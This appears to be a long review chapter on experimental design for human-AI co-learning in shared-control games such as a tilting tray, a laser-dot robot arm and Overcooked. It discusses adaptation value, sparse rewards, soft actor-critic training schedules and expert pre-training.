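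The robot in this system has the target's position, so it could make the whole reach without the patient if the designers replaced u with sgn(e_x), the same simple rule it already follows on its own axes. They keep the patient in control of progress because participation matters in rehabilitation. On the tilting tray, one player controlling both axes would still have a difficult ball game to learn.

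The two systems also handle time differently. The tray's frames follow a fixed clock, and the ball keeps rolling while a player hesitates. The rehabilitation arm waits to take its next step until its tip is within a set distance of the current waypoint and has begun to settle. The user can choose a large distance for speed or a small one for accuracy. Li and colleagues assume that a user gives the wrong command 20% of the time on the faster setting and 10% of the time on the slower one. If all steps are the same size, each one then advances the arm by an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of a step on the faster setting and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on the slower one, so the faster setting has to save enough time per step to make up for its extra mistakes.

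This arrangement should be less tiring, but the evidence is limited. Li and colleagues compared their control methods only in simulations with a simulated user. Healthy volunteers then used a pressure sensor to control one axis of a simulated arm, and the researchers have yet to test the physical arm. The claim that the system reduces mental effort is based on its simpler commands, since no one has measured users' workload.

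A study that did measure workload suggests that automatic help may not make control feel much easier. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), muscle signals controlled a mobile robot in the home, either directly or with an automatic alignment function. By the last day, a task with a cup took less time with the automatic function and usability ratings were higher, but workload ratings were about the same in both modes. The function did not split control by axis, so the comparison with Li and colleagues' arm is loose, but the result is a good reason to ask users about effort instead of inferring it from the number of commands.

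Designers of assistive robots also worry that a robot that does too much can erode the user's sense of control. Splitting control by axis might avoid some of this, because the robot never overrides the user on the user's own axis. Tsitos and Dagioglou asked participants three times during the session to rate their control over the robot from 1 to 9. Ratings rose in both groups and were higher among people whose agent had borrowed moves from an expert's policy, although the keys worked the same way for everyone. A more capable partner on the other axis seems to have made people feel more in control. But participants also had to consider in their rating how much their actions had contributed to the outcome, and the group with the borrowed moves won far more games, so some of the difference may just come from winning.

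## When a partner is needed but adapting to that partner is not

A task can require two players without giving either a reason to pay attention to the other. The solo baselines show only whether a player needs a partner. Collaboration researchers usually want to know more, such as whether a player has to learn how this particular partner behaves.

### Adaptation value in two small games

The adaptation value of a task is how much better a player does by fitting its behaviour to its particular partner than by using the best fixed behaviour. A fixed behaviour here means a single policy that the player uses with everyone. It can respond to the present situation, such as where a ball is, but not to anything the player has learned about this partner. With J for the expected return of two policies, as before:

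adaptation value = E[ max J(π₁, π₂) ] − max E[ J(π₁, π₂) ]

Each maximum is over the player's own policies π₁, and each average is over the partners π₂ it might meet. On the left, the player chooses the best policy for each partner after finding out who that partner is, while on the right it must choose one policy for all of them. Decision theorists use the same subtraction to calculate what a piece of information is worth.

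Suppose two players sit in separate rooms, each with a button, and the team scores 1 if both press and 0 otherwise. Neither player can win alone, but pressing is the best choice whatever the partner does. If 80% of partners press, a player who knows whether its partner will press averages 0.8, and so does a player who always presses. The adaptation value is therefore 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.

Now suppose the foraging game is reduced to a single move. Each player picks one of two doors without seeing the other's choice, and the team scores 1 if they pick the same door. Half of all partners always use the left door and half always use the right. A player who knows its partner's habit always scores 1, while one who doesn't averages at most 0.5, so the adaptation value is 0.5.

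Several of the usual baselines give the same scores in both games. A player scores 0 with an absent partner and 0.5 with one who chooses at random, and one person controlling both players scores 1.

The adaptation value also depends on who the partners are. If 90% of them use the left door, always going left scores 0.9 and the adaptation value falls to 0.1. If every partner picks a door at random each time, the adaptation value is 0 because there is no habit to learn. Researchers can therefore use a random partner to test whether a task needs two players, but not whether they have to adapt.

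Players rarely know a stranger's habits in advance, but they can learn them. Over ten rounds with one partner, a player who guesses in the first round and then copies the partner's last choice averages (0.5 + 9) / 10 = 0.95.

*Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (2023) describes a task in a related way, by counting the policies a player would need. A minimum coverage set contains a best response to every possible teammate, and removing any policy would leave some teammate without one. The button game needs one policy and the door game needs two. However, the count does not measure how much a mismatch lowers the score. A task might need fifty policies even if using the wrong one barely lowers the score.

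### Why failing with strangers is weak evidence

An agent can do badly with a new partner even when the task does not have a high adaptation value, as in a small game from *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025). Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. He needs Alice to do better than chance, but the odd-or-even rule works with every possible Alice.

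Ten pairs learned this game together but failed when the experimenters swapped partners between pairs. Each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice tended to light. A Bob who had trained with an Alice pressing at random got a perfect score with all ten Alices. The Bobs who failed needed practice with unfamiliar bulbs and did not need to know more about their partners.

Much the same is true of Forced Coordination, the Overcooked kitchen in which neither cook can make soup alone. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 199 with their training partners and 138 with strangers. Gessler and colleagues then collected situations that arose when different agents played together and started training games from them. Each agent still practised only with its own partner, but the gap between scores with partners and with strangers fell from 61 points to 8. In Counter Circuit, where one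 cook can do everything, the same training reduced the gap from 104 to 44. These agents, at least, had less reason to adapt to their partners in the kitchen that requires cooperation than in the one where it is optional.

An agent that learns only from reward also has little reason to learn about its partner if the knowledge would not change what it does. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Overcooked with agents that had a memory but no dedicated mechanism for modelling others. The agents' partners differed in how fast they prepared ingredients and how fast they served soup. In the main condition, the agent decided which of these jobs its partner did.

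The researchers then tried to read the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. Their readings were most accurate when the agent had trained with many partners and could assign the jobs, and much less accurate when it had no influence over the partner. This fits the idea that agents learn what is useful to them. But an agent that assigns the jobs can also watch a partner try both, so it may have had better evidence about the speeds as well as more use for them.

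### One axis each in an open square

Movement tasks can have the same structure as the button game. Suppose a dot must reach a target in an empty square, and one player moves it left and right while the other moves it up and down. Each player can bring the dot to the right position on their own axis, stop, and wait. This is the best plan whatever the partner does, because the partner cannot push the dot off the player's coordinate and nothing blocks the way. The team finishes when the slower player arrives:

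T = max(T_x, T_y)

Here T_x and T_y are the times the two players take to settle on their own axes. Either player can help by being quicker or more accurate, but neither gains from learning the other's habits. The game requires cooperation and has an adaptation value of 0.

Tsitos and Dagioglou's robot-arm game is very close to this. A laser pointer on the arm projects a red dot onto a table. Each game starts with the dot at a corner of a 20 cm square, and the team has 30 seconds to bring it to the middle. The person's three keys accelerate the dot away from them, accelerate it towards them, or leave its speed unchanged. The agent has the same three options for moving the dot from side to side. To win, the team must bring the dot within 1 cm of the middle while it is moving slower than 5 cm per second.

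The expert, who was one of the researchers, won five of ten games with a random agent. A map of the dot's positions shows that the expert brought the arm level with the target and kept it in a narrow band, while the agent moved it from side to side. The agent might eventually carry the dot into the target slowly enough to win.

This took some luck, because the agent chose a new action every 200 milliseconds, and one push for that long changes the dot's speed by 8 cm per second, which is over the limit. The dot had to be almost still, or turning round, when it was near the middle. Ten games are also too few to estimate the win rate well, since five wins would be unsurprising for any true rate between about 20% and 80%. But a random agent has no habits to learn, so the expert cannot have won by adapting to it.

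The layout of Tsitos and Dagioglou's task supports the claim that the agent has to learn to control its own axis, which is weaker than their claim that the task makes collaborative learning necessary. The expert team's later improvement to ten wins in ten could have come entirely from the agent learning to stop at the right place. New players also won about eight of their first ten training games with an agent that borrowed moves from an expert team, as one would expect if a single policy suits nearly everyone.

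A partner's skill can matter a great deal while the agent is learning the game, even if the finished players have no need to adapt to each other. The agent receives its reward for success only when both players are in position. If it stops in exactly the right place while the person overshoots, it gets the same penalty as if it had done badly. An expert who waits level with the target removes most of this confusion, because the agent's own movements then decide whether the team wins.

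### How walls tie the axes together

If there is a block in the middle of the square, and the dot starts in the lower left corner with the target in the upper right, the dot can go along the bottom and up the right side, or up the left side and along the top. The horizontal player has to move first on the first route, and the vertical player on the second. The dot runs into the block if both move at once, and stays where it is if both wait.

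This is a movement version of the door game. Suppose half of all partners always move first and half always wait, and the game is lost if both players move first or both wait. A player who knows which type of partner they have can do the opposite and score 1, while a player who always moves first, or always waits, averages 0.5. The adaptation value is again 0.5.

With more time, it would fall, because a player could wait a moment and then go first if the dot had not moved, which works with both kinds of partner. The block couples the axes, meaning that the best move on one axis depends on where the dot is on the other. This coupling makes a player watch the dot's position on both axes, but it makes knowledge of the partner valuable only if partners differ in ways that the dot's position doesn't reveal in time.

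Shafti and colleagues' tray has strong coupling because its barrier runs diagonally. The ball has the most room when it rolls through the opening at a right angle to the barrier, which takes movement on both axes at once. If one player instead holds the ball level with the middle of the opening while the other rolls it straight across, the ball meets the opening at 45 degrees. This reduces the effective width of the 9 cm gap to 9 / √2, or about 6.4 cm, leaving a 6 cm ball less than 2 mm to spare on each side. (This assumes that the walls are thin and the axes run parallel to the tray's sides. Thicker walls would leave even less room.) Holding one axis still, which worked well for the expert in the open square, should therefore rarely work here.

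The tray's delay gives the agent another reason to know its partner, because an agent whose commands take effect late will do better if it can predict what the person will do next.

### The objection that separate axes decouple the players

Maÿe, Wang and Engel (2021), in *Neuronal Oscillatory Signatures of Joint Attention and Intersubjectivity in Arrhythmic Coaction*, raised a serious doubt about tasks of this kind, including their own. They had 14 pairs of people tilt a tablet to keep a virtual ball on a moving target, with each person controlling one axis. In a comparison condition, each person had a separate ball and target. They recorded both people's brain activity and looked for coordination between the two brains, but none of their seven measures differed reliably between the conditions.

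Discussing this result, they wrote that control along orthogonal axes "completely decoupled both agents' action and effect spaces". Each person's movements affected only their own part of the outcome, so the task might lack the adjustment to a partner that the researchers consider crucial to joint action.

For their game, the objection is right, and the scoring formula shows why. The team's error at each moment was

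√(Δx² + Δy²)

where Δx and Δy are the ball's distances from the target on the two axes. Whatever Δy is, a smaller Δx always reduces the error. The board was open, so each person could simply track the target on their own axis.

Other results from the experiment are consistent with this. Each pair practised together for six days, and on the eighth day everyone played with someone new. Maÿe and colleagues found no significant differences between that day's data and the data from the day before, when people had played with their usual partner. People's ratings of the collaboration also agreed closely with their ratings of their own performance, but hardly at all with their partner's rating of the collaboration. The absence of a link between the partners' brains is weaker evidence, because the game also had no rhythm, and Maÿe and colleagues suggest that shared rhythms may explain some of the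 links found in other studies.

The objection does not apply to the walled tray, where a move that helps at one position on the partner's axis sends the ball into the barrier at another. Tjomsland and colleagues designed the tray to make a partner necessary, but its walls also make each player's best move depend on what the other does.

An experiment with obstacles appears to give the objection some support. *Effects of Complementary Control on the Coordination Dynamics of Joint-Action* (Rigoli, Romero and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which nine pairs and nine individuals used two joysticks to steer a virtual marble around ten pegs. Each joystick controlled both axes in one condition and only one axis in another. In a third, each had full control of one axis and half-strength control of the other. Pairs moved between targets about as fast as individuals and hit slightly fewer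 obstacles, though the difference in hits could have been due to chance.

The joysticks' movements were least alike when each controlled one axis. The two movement patterns repeated each other 2.2% of the time on average, against 4.7% when both joysticks controlled both axes. But the measure compared the two joysticks' movements along the same axis, left-right with left-right and forward-back with forward-back. When each joystick controlled one axis, one of the two movements in every comparison had no effect on the board. The measure would hardly detect a player carefully timing a sideways move to fit the partner's forward move. Rigoli and colleagues show that people stop copying each other's movements under this split, but not how much they adjust to each other.

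### Estimating adaptation value by swapping partners

The tray experiments did not measure adaptation value, but Shafti and colleagues' method of having people play with each other's agents could estimate it. Suppose three people each train an agent and then play with all three. These win rates are invented.

| | Anna's agent | Ben's agent | Cara's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 60% | 30% |
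| Ben | 40% | 65% | 35% |
| Cara | 45% | 55% | 60% |

Everyone does best with their own agent. Those three scores average 65%, while the six scores with borrowed agents average about 44%. The adaptation value is only 65 − 60 = 5 percentage points, because the group would average 60% if everyone used Ben's agent. Most of the 21-point gap between own and borrowed agents arises because the other two agents are worse with nearly everyone.

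Real estimates would need many games in each cell, because picking each person's best score favors scores that were high by luck. They would apply only to the agents in the table. A better all-round agent might reduce the adaptation value further, and longer training with each person might raise it.

### When people adjust to each other

Experiments with pairs of people give a better idea of which ways of splitting control lead partners to adapt. Wahn and colleagues contrast distributed control, which the tray task uses, with redundant control, in which both people can take the same actions and divide the work as they like.

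Knoblich and Jordan (2000), in *Constraints of Embodiment on Action Coordination*, used an early version of their two-key task, a form of distributed control with very strong coupling. The players try to keep a tracker on a target that moves across a screen and reverses at each edge. After R presses of the right key and L presses of the left key, the tracker's velocity is

v = k(R − L)

where k is the effect of one press. If one person has pressed five times, the other must press five times to stop the tracker, so the right number of presses for one player depends directly on what the other has done.

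The task is hardest at the edges, where the target reverses. The tracker takes several presses to turn, so it is best to brake before the reversal, even though this briefly increases the error. In a pair, one person has to start braking while the other may still be chasing the target.

Fifteen pairs and 15 individuals each played 120 short trials, and the pairs caught up with the individuals after two-thirds of the session. Pairs started braking further from the edge than individuals did, which would leave time to overcome the partner's opposing presses. At first, pairs also turned the tracker at quite different distances from the left and right edges. With practice, the two distances became almost as similar as they were for individuals, as if the partners had agreed where to turn, although they could not see or speak to each other.

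Both people in that experiment heard a tone for every key press. Pairs were later found to improve only with such tones. Knoblich and Jordan (2003), in *Action Coordination in Groups and Individuals*, concluded from this that people need information about each other's actions to learn to plan ahead together. Even with the tones, pairs did only as well as individuals. The tracker's velocity depends only on R − L, so two presses each way leave it at the same velocity as no presses at all. The tones may have helped by letting a player tell these cases apart.

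Partners with redundant control can adjust closely to each other in tasks that one person could do alone. In *Haptically Linked Dyads*, Reed, Peshkin and colleagues (2006) had people turn a crank with a handle at each end to bring a mark onto a target. Partners were separated by a curtain and asked not to speak. People working alone took 680 milliseconds on average. Pairs were about 55 milliseconds faster than the average of their two members and about 25 milliseconds faster than the quicker member, even though the experimenters had doubled the crank's inertia for pairs.

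Although cooperation was optional in this task, many pairs divided the work without discussion, with one person doing more to speed the crank up and the other doing more to slow it down. They also pushed against each other much of the time, and some people thought their partner was getting in the way.

Wahn and colleagues describe a follow-up that replaced the partner with a recording of human movements. People still believed they were working with someone, but no roles emerged and the advantage disappeared. A designer could use the same test on other tasks. In the open square, a recording of a competent partner should work about as well as a live partner if the starting positions match. If a live partner does much better, the partner's ability to respond probably contributes to the result.

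Pairs do not always benefit from being free to divide the work. In *Role specialization enables superior task performance by human dyads than individuals*, Takai, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied eight pairs who moved a virtual beam while keeping it level. When the beam behaved as if its pivot were far to one side, one partner gradually took the lead and pushed harder, and pairs ended up tilting the beam less than individuals using both hands. When the pivot was in the centre, no stable roles appeared and pairs did worse than individuals. The experimenters had told the partners that they were doing separate tasks and should ignore each other, so the roles must have developed through the forces they felt in their handles.

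This kind of adjustment can be hard to separate from the work of the stronger partner. In *Joint control of visually guided actions* (2021), Painter, Kim and colleagues had 20 pairs share a cursor that moved according to the average of their inputs. The pairs hit the target on 79% of trials, the same rate as the stronger partner alone, while the weaker partner alone hit it on 65%. The researchers cite as evidence of live coordination that people did far better with the visible cursor than with a hidden one calculated from the same movements. But people would steer a hidden cursor badly even if they ignored their partner, so this comparison cannot isolate coordination.

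Partners may also avoid the need to adapt by taking turns. Hafkamp, Casanova and Bootsma (2023), in *Freezing and freeing of degrees of freedom in joint action learning*, had two people hold the ends of a 2-metre beam and roll a golf ball back and forth between two targets. Each end needs support, but one person can play the game with the other end resting on a fixed pole. Pairs of beginners tended to recreate that arrangement, with one person keeping still while the other moved. Pairs whose members had first practised alone with the pole did this less often, and more often had one person raise an end while the other lowered theirs.

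## Making the task hard enough to study and easy enough to learn

A task that makes partners adapt to each other is useless in an experiment if they cannot learn it in the time a volunteer will give. It can also be so easy for one partner that the team's score does not show what the other is learning. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) reports both problems from trials of software that runs such games in a web browser.

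McDonald and Gonzalez first used Cramped Room, a small Overcooked kitchen. Eighteen pairs of people played 20 rounds and improved steadily. Another 23 people played with a trained agent that did not change during the session, and their scores stayed flat. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the work by itself, which masked any improvement in the people. The people delivered a growing share of the soups, but this did not change the total.

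The second game was Slime Volleyball, in which players jump to keep a ball off their side of a court. After 30 points, people had improved little or not at all, whether they played against a person or an agent. The game is competitive, so we can't use it to study teamwork, but shared tasks can have the same problem: researchers can't study learning if nobody gets better at the task.

### What an agent can learn from a lost game

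A hard task causes extra trouble when the agent has to learn during the session. On the tilting tray, Shafti and colleagues give the agent −1 for every frame that passes without success and +10 for the frame in which the ball reaches the hole. A game lasts at most 200 frames. If the pair wins on frame k, the undiscounted return is

−(k − 1) + 10 = 11 − k

A win on frame 100 therefore returns −89, a win on the very last frame returns −189, and a timeout returns −200.

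This is a sparse reward, meaning that the pair gets no credit for progress unless it reaches the goal. A pair whose ball stops a centimetre from the hole gets the same −200 as one whose ball never leaves its corner. The −1s favour quick wins over slow ones, but a pair that never wins gets −200 every time, so the agent has no way to tell good actions from bad.

How often pairs lose all of their early games depends on their chance of winning at the start. If that chance is 5% per game, about 60% of pairs will lose all of their first ten games. If it is 20%, about 11% will.

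An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so a new pair wins about as often as a person with a random partner. This win rate is one of the solo baselines, and it must be low if the agent's skill is to matter, so a designer cannot simply make early wins common. But it must also be above zero, or the agent will never learn.

One solution is to reward progress as well as success, for example whenever the ball gets closer to the hole. Tsitos and Dagioglou warn that changing the reward can change which policy the agent learns, although they cite a method that avoids this. On the tray, distance would be a poor measure of progress anyway, because a ball pressed against the barrier may be close to the hole with no way through.

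### Why the agent keeps its old games

Collecting experience with a person is slow. The tray task runs at five frames a second, so an hour of play yields at most 18,000 frames. McDonald and Gonzalez's software can run 1,024 Overcooked kitchens at once, simulating 5.6 million steps a second. A person would need about 311 hours to play that many steps at the tray task's speed.

Shafti and colleagues therefore chose soft actor-critic, a learning method that can use each frame many times. It works as follows.

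1. The actor, a small neural network, is the agent's policy. It takes the current state and gives a probability distribution over actions, from which the agent draws its next move.
2. After each frame, the agent stores the state, its action, the reward and the next state in a memory known as a replay buffer.
3. A second part, the critic, estimates Q(s, a₂), the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a₂ in state s and then follows its policy. The program draws a random batch of stored frames and moves each estimate towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward in that frame and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state.
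4. The program then adjusts the actor so that it chooses actions with high Q more often.

One round of steps 3 and 4 is a gradient update. The "soft" in the name refers to a bonus for keeping the policy varied, which enters through the value of a state:

V(s) = E[ Q(s, a₂) − α log π₂(a₂ | s) ]

The last term is larger when the agent spreads its choices over many actions, and α sets its weight. This bonus keeps the agent exploring, which it must do to find the hole, but it also makes the agent a less predictable partner during training. In test games, Shafti and colleagues remove the randomness by always using the middle of the distribution.

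Step 3 shows why reusing frames matters. Suppose the pair wins for the first time. The first update on the winning frame raises only the estimate for the last move. The estimate for the move before it rises when a later update uses the new value, and so on back through the game, one frame per update. It may take dozens of updates for a win to affect the estimates for the moves that set it up. If the agent threw away each frame after one use, the pair would have to win repeatedly to get the same effect.

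Leaving out the bonus for variety, and with the discount factor of 0.99 that Tsitos and Dagioglou used, the critic's estimate for an endless run of −1s would eventually reach −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100 from any position. A certain win ten frames away is worth about 0.5, and one 50 frames away about −33. Once the critic has learned such differences, the agent can prefer moves that bring a win closer, but before the first win every position looks equally bad.

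Soft actor-critic can reuse old steps because it is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy would not choose. In an experiment by Lygerakis and colleagues, each run had 70 training games of up to 200 steps, for a maximum of 14,000 steps. The larger of their two training schedules made 154,000 updates, each on a batch of 256 stored steps, so the agent used each step at least 2,800 times on average.

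An agent cannot replay a success that never happened, and it can lose the few successes it has if it discards old frames to keep up with its partner. In their main experiment, Shafti and colleagues kept only the latest 1,000 frames, or five full games. If a weak pair wins once and then loses five games, the win drops out of the memory.

### Ten people and their untrained agents

Before their main experiment, Shafti and colleagues ran a pilot to see whether an agent could learn the tray game in one session. One person played 3,500 frames (less than 12 minutes) with an untrained agent. After every 500 frames, the agent made 20,000 updates and the two played ten test games. They learned to win within the time limit, and their results became more consistent.

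Ten other people then each trained a new agent. They played eight games, waited for 30,000 updates, played seven more and waited for another 30,000. This took about half an hour, including at most ten minutes of play. Each person then played ten test games with the agent and ten with a human expert, one of the system's designers, who controlled the agent's axis. The two humans could not see each other or communicate.

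For five of the ten people, scores with the agent and with the expert did not differ significantly. The other five did worse with the agent. This is impressive for an agent with ten minutes of experience, but with only ten games per partner, a real difference could easily go unnoticed. The comparison also does not separate the effect of skill from the effect of practising together, because the expert was far more skilled but, unlike the agent, had not practised with the person. Everyone also played with the expert last, when they had more experience.

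The people who did worse with their agents had also reached the goal at most once in their first 500 frames, or 100 seconds of play. This is as expected from the reward arithmetic, since an agent with no early wins has little to learn from. Shafti and colleagues point out that these people may also have just been worse at the game. A weak player would win less often in both the first 500 frames and the test games, even if early wins didn't help the agent learn.

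The lucky team that Tsitos and Dagioglou excluded also won early and then pulled ahead. This is consistent with the first explanation but doesn't prove it, because the person on that team may have been unusually good as well as lucky. A better test would add the same number of recorded wins to the memories of randomly chosen agents, then compare how pairs with and without those wins progress.

### When to make the updates

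The person has nothing to do during the long breaks when the agent updates. Lygerakis and colleagues looked for an update schedule that would shorten this wait in their keyboard version of the tray task. The agent made its main updates in a break after every ten training games, with seven breaks per run. In some runs, it also updated once after every step of play.

They compared 154,000 updates with 28,000, counting both kinds. Learning was faster and steadier with 154,000 updates, but the session was longer. They then tried 28,000 updates again, giving each break half as many as the one before. If all the updates come in the breaks, the first break had about 14,100 and the last had 220. This schedule led to about the same learning as 154,000 updates and took about 25 minutes less.

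The saving is plausible. Tsitos and Dagioglou report that 14,000 updates took about three minutes on their equipment. At that speed, 154,000 updates would take about 33 minutes and 28,000 would take about six, a difference of 27 minutes.

Front-loading 28,000 updates also took 20% to 28% less time than spreading the same number evenly, so fewer updates cannot explain the difference. A better agent may have shortened the games, since wins end a game early, but Lygerakis and colleagues say that playing time did not change between conditions.

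The result comes from only two participants, each doing three runs per condition, so it is a useful hint for designers but may not carry over to beginners. Front-loading devotes half of the updates to the first ten games. If those games contain no wins, most of those updates will be wasted, and a pair that includes a beginner might do better to delay them until its first win.

### Starting with an expert's help

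Tsitos and Dagioglou addressed the shortage of early wins by having the agent in their robot-arm game borrow moves from a policy trained by an expert. Eight people played with this agent. In the first training game, it took each move from the expert's policy with a probability of 70%. The probability fell by one percentage point per game, reaching 1% in the seventieth. In the test games, the agent used only its own policy. A comparison group, which had eight people after the lucky team was excluded, played with an agent that learned without help.

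The moves borrowed from the expert gave the agent successes to store from the start. Its buffer could hold a million frames, and the 70 training games contained at most 10,500, so it never discarded an early win. By the end, teams with the expert's help won nearly all their test games in about four seconds each, while unaided teams still lost most of theirs.

Tsitos and Dagioglou conclude that the help halved the training time, from 73.1 minutes to 33.7. But the experiment does not show how long an unaided team would need to reach the aided teams' standard, because hardly any unaided team reached it. Both groups played 150 games of up to 30 seconds, so no team could play for longer than 75 minutes. An average of 73.1 means that the unaided teams ran out of time in nearly every game. The aided teams finished sooner because games ended early when they won.

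Excluding the lucky team, the best performer in the comparison group, sharpened the contrast between the groups. The gap is so large that the main finding would probably hold with the team included, but a reader interested in how co-learning starts would want that team in the data.

People who had the expert's help also rated the team as more fluent, meaning it worked together more smoothly. They gave the robot higher marks as a teammate and for the team's improvement. Both groups had fairly low trust in the robot. The aided group rated their own contribution higher but didn't give the robot similar credit, even though the robot had started with most of the skill.

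Ratings like these are poor evidence of learning. People in the unaided group also felt they had improved, though their team kept losing. They may have been right, since they could have become better at using the keys without affecting the score.

### What the expert leaves to learn together

If an agent starts with an expert's policy, a good final score may be weak evidence of co-learning, because the person may just be getting used to a competent partner. Tsitos and Dagioglou recognise a trade-off between general skill and fitting a particular person. They think starting with an expert's moves is unlikely to restrict a player's own style in their game, where the player only chooses among three keys, but could do so in a task like the tray.

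Stavrou (2024), in *Transfer Learning exploiting Demonstrations in a Human-Robot Interactive Game*, tried a less direct form of help in the same game. The agent first trained on recordings of ten games that an expert had won. It then learned from both those recordings and its games with the new person, and the share of recordings shrank over time. The agent chose all its moves using its own policy, so the person never played directly with the expert's policy.

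In a follow-up with eight people, teams that had this help scored close to the maximum from the third set of ten test games onward. In Tsitos and Dagioglou's experiment, the aided teams reached the expert's level only near the end. But the groups were very small and the starting agents differed, so this is weak evidence that recordings work better than borrowed moves.

Stavrou concluded from maps of the robot arm's movements that the expert's strategy "seems to constrain personal strategies", since unaided teams moved the arm over more of the square. But the maps show only one team from each group, and the wider movement may reflect failure rather than personal style. The shortest route in an open square is a straight line from the corner to the middle, so any team that masters the game will end up near it, with or without an expert.

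This game was therefore poorly suited to detecting a loss of co-learning. Its layout lets one good policy suit nearly every partner, so there was little adaptation to individual partners for the expert to remove. The expert did remove the period in which two beginners work out the task, which matters for studies of that period.

The tray task is more informative, because the agents in Shafti and colleagues' main experiment all started from the same partly trained policy. It had been trained through eight games with an expert, followed by 30,000 updates. It was useful around the barrier but moved too coarsely near the hole. Shafti and colleagues mapped how far four of the seven final agents had departed from this policy. In two successful pairs, the agent had changed most near the hole and had kept more of its behaviour around the barrier. In two weak pairs, the pattern was reversed. Light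 pre-training evidently left the agents plenty to learn, but they could also lose useful behaviour.

To find out what a session added, a designer could keep an untouched copy of the starting agent and have each person play with it again at the end. If people do just as well with the copy, their own agent has learned nothing that helps them. If they do better with their own agent, it may have adapted to them or become more skilled in general. Having them also play with agents trained by other people would help distinguish these two explanations.

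Untrained agents also differ from one another. Stavrou had an expert play with 15 agents that differed only in their networks' random starting values. Some did nearly as well as trained agents, while others struggled badly. He gave every unaided participant the agent with the middle result. In the follow-up, their teams scored about 80 by the sixth set of test games, compared with about 20 for the unaided teams in Tsitos and Dagioglou's experiment and about 140 for an expert. With so few participants, better players could explain some of this gap, but luck in the starting network can clearly be mistaken for a difference between partners.

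An expert can also help a designer tell a hard task from a faulty learning method. In Stavrou's first experiment, with 16 people, even the expert's team levelled off at about 70. Stavrou suspected a change he had made to the network's activation function, the formula each artificial neuron uses to turn its inputs into an output. After he restored the earlier settings, the expert's team again reached about 140. Without the expert's result, he could easily have blamed the participants or the game.

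### Agents that arrive already trained

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 avoids the shortage of human data by training the agent before the session. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) describes a robot whose force commands add to the operator's. The robot trains with either a learned or a fixed stand-in for the human. Its policy stays frozen when real operators replace the stand-in, so any adaptation during the session must come from the operator.

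Other agents are trained in advance but can still adapt to a new partner. The agent in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) chooses from a set of skills to suit its partner's ability and style. When it played Overcooked with people, it earned 22% to 47% more reward than a rival method. The agent in *CooT* (2025) uses a record of its games with the current partner to decide how to play. Thirty-six people each played eight rounds in a row with every agent in the study, and half liked the CooT agent best.

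Such agents can adjust within a few games because they do not have to discover the task, but the person still does. *NestRL* (2026), which trains agents for mutual adaptation, gave participants one practice game and ten games with simple rule-based agents before the main rounds. These early games make it less likely that the results reflect people learning the controls.

These designs suit studies of how partners adjust to each other once the agent is competent, but they cannot show how two beginners learn a task together. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, found that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, so to tell the two kinds of study apart, a reader has to check whether the agent was still learning when it started working with the person.

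### Settings that change the difficulty

A designer can usually make a task easier or harder without changing how it divides the controls. The table lists six settings that do this, with their effects. Apart from the row on pre-training, the effects are predictions based on how the games work rather than measurements.

| Setting | Examples | Effect on learning | Effect on interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
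| Dynamics | An open square, or a ball rolling between walls | Momentum and obstacles make early wins rarer | Walls make each player's best move depend on the other axis |
| Delay | Up to 300 milliseconds on the tray | Players must act earlier, and the results of an action are harder to recognise | Predicting the partner becomes more valuable |
| Time limit | 30 or 40 seconds | More time gives more wins, but each loss costs the person more effort | Lucky wins become more common, and a player has more time to wait for the other |
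| Tolerance | A target circle with a radius of 1 cm | A larger target gives more early wins | A careless or random partner does less harm |
| Action set | Three keys, or continuous tilting | Fewer actions take less time to explore and less motor skill | The partner is still necessary, but has fewer styles of play to adapt to |
| Pre-training | None, a few games, or an expert's policy | Wins come sooner | The partner is still necessary, but the two have less to work out together |

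Small changes to a task can have large effects. In Tsitos and Dagioglou's game, the target circle covers about 0.8% of the square. Doubling its radius to 2 cm would raise this to about 3.1%, so a dot moving at random would be over the target four times as often. The agent would succeed more often early on, and the random-partner baseline would also rise.

Pre-training is the only setting in the table that can produce early wins without making the game easier for a random partner. It is the natural choice when the task has to stay hard, unless researchers need to observe the agent learning from scratch. In that case, a larger target or a longer time limit is probably better. The designer can also start with a large target and shrink it as the pair improves, but scores from different stages would not be comparable.

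Teams' starting performance also shouldn't be too high. Tsitos and Dagioglou's aided teams won most of their training games from the start, so the number of wins had little room to rise. Measures such as time taken or distance travelled can still show improvement when this happens.

### A game with adjustable difficulty

*Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions* (Haduong, 2025) introduces CPS-TaskForge (CPS stands for collaborative problem solving), a tool that lets researchers change many such settings without writing a new game. It generates tower-defence games, in which players spend a limited budget on towers that stop enemies from reaching their base. Players first plan where to put the towers and then watch the attack. Researchers can change the map, the enemies, the budget, the planning time and how players communicate, and can decide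 whether players may move towers during the attack.

The tool comes with a checklist of ten design questions, adapted from a framework the OECD developed for its 2015 PISA tests of school students. The questions cover how long a round takes, how difficulty changes with repetition, how many solutions exist, how much stress players are under and how the players depend on each other, among other things. Haduong's example of dependence is a level that the team cannot beat without support towers. If only one player can build them, the others depend on that player.

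Haduong tried the tool with 12 teams of three or four people and no AI players. Each person could build two to four kinds of tower that nobody else could. Teams played each of three levels three times in a 90-minute session. Later levels were harder because enemies came from more directions and there was less room to build. Haduong used the first four teams, a third of those recruited, only to set the difficulty. Other studies may need to set aside a similar share for calibration.

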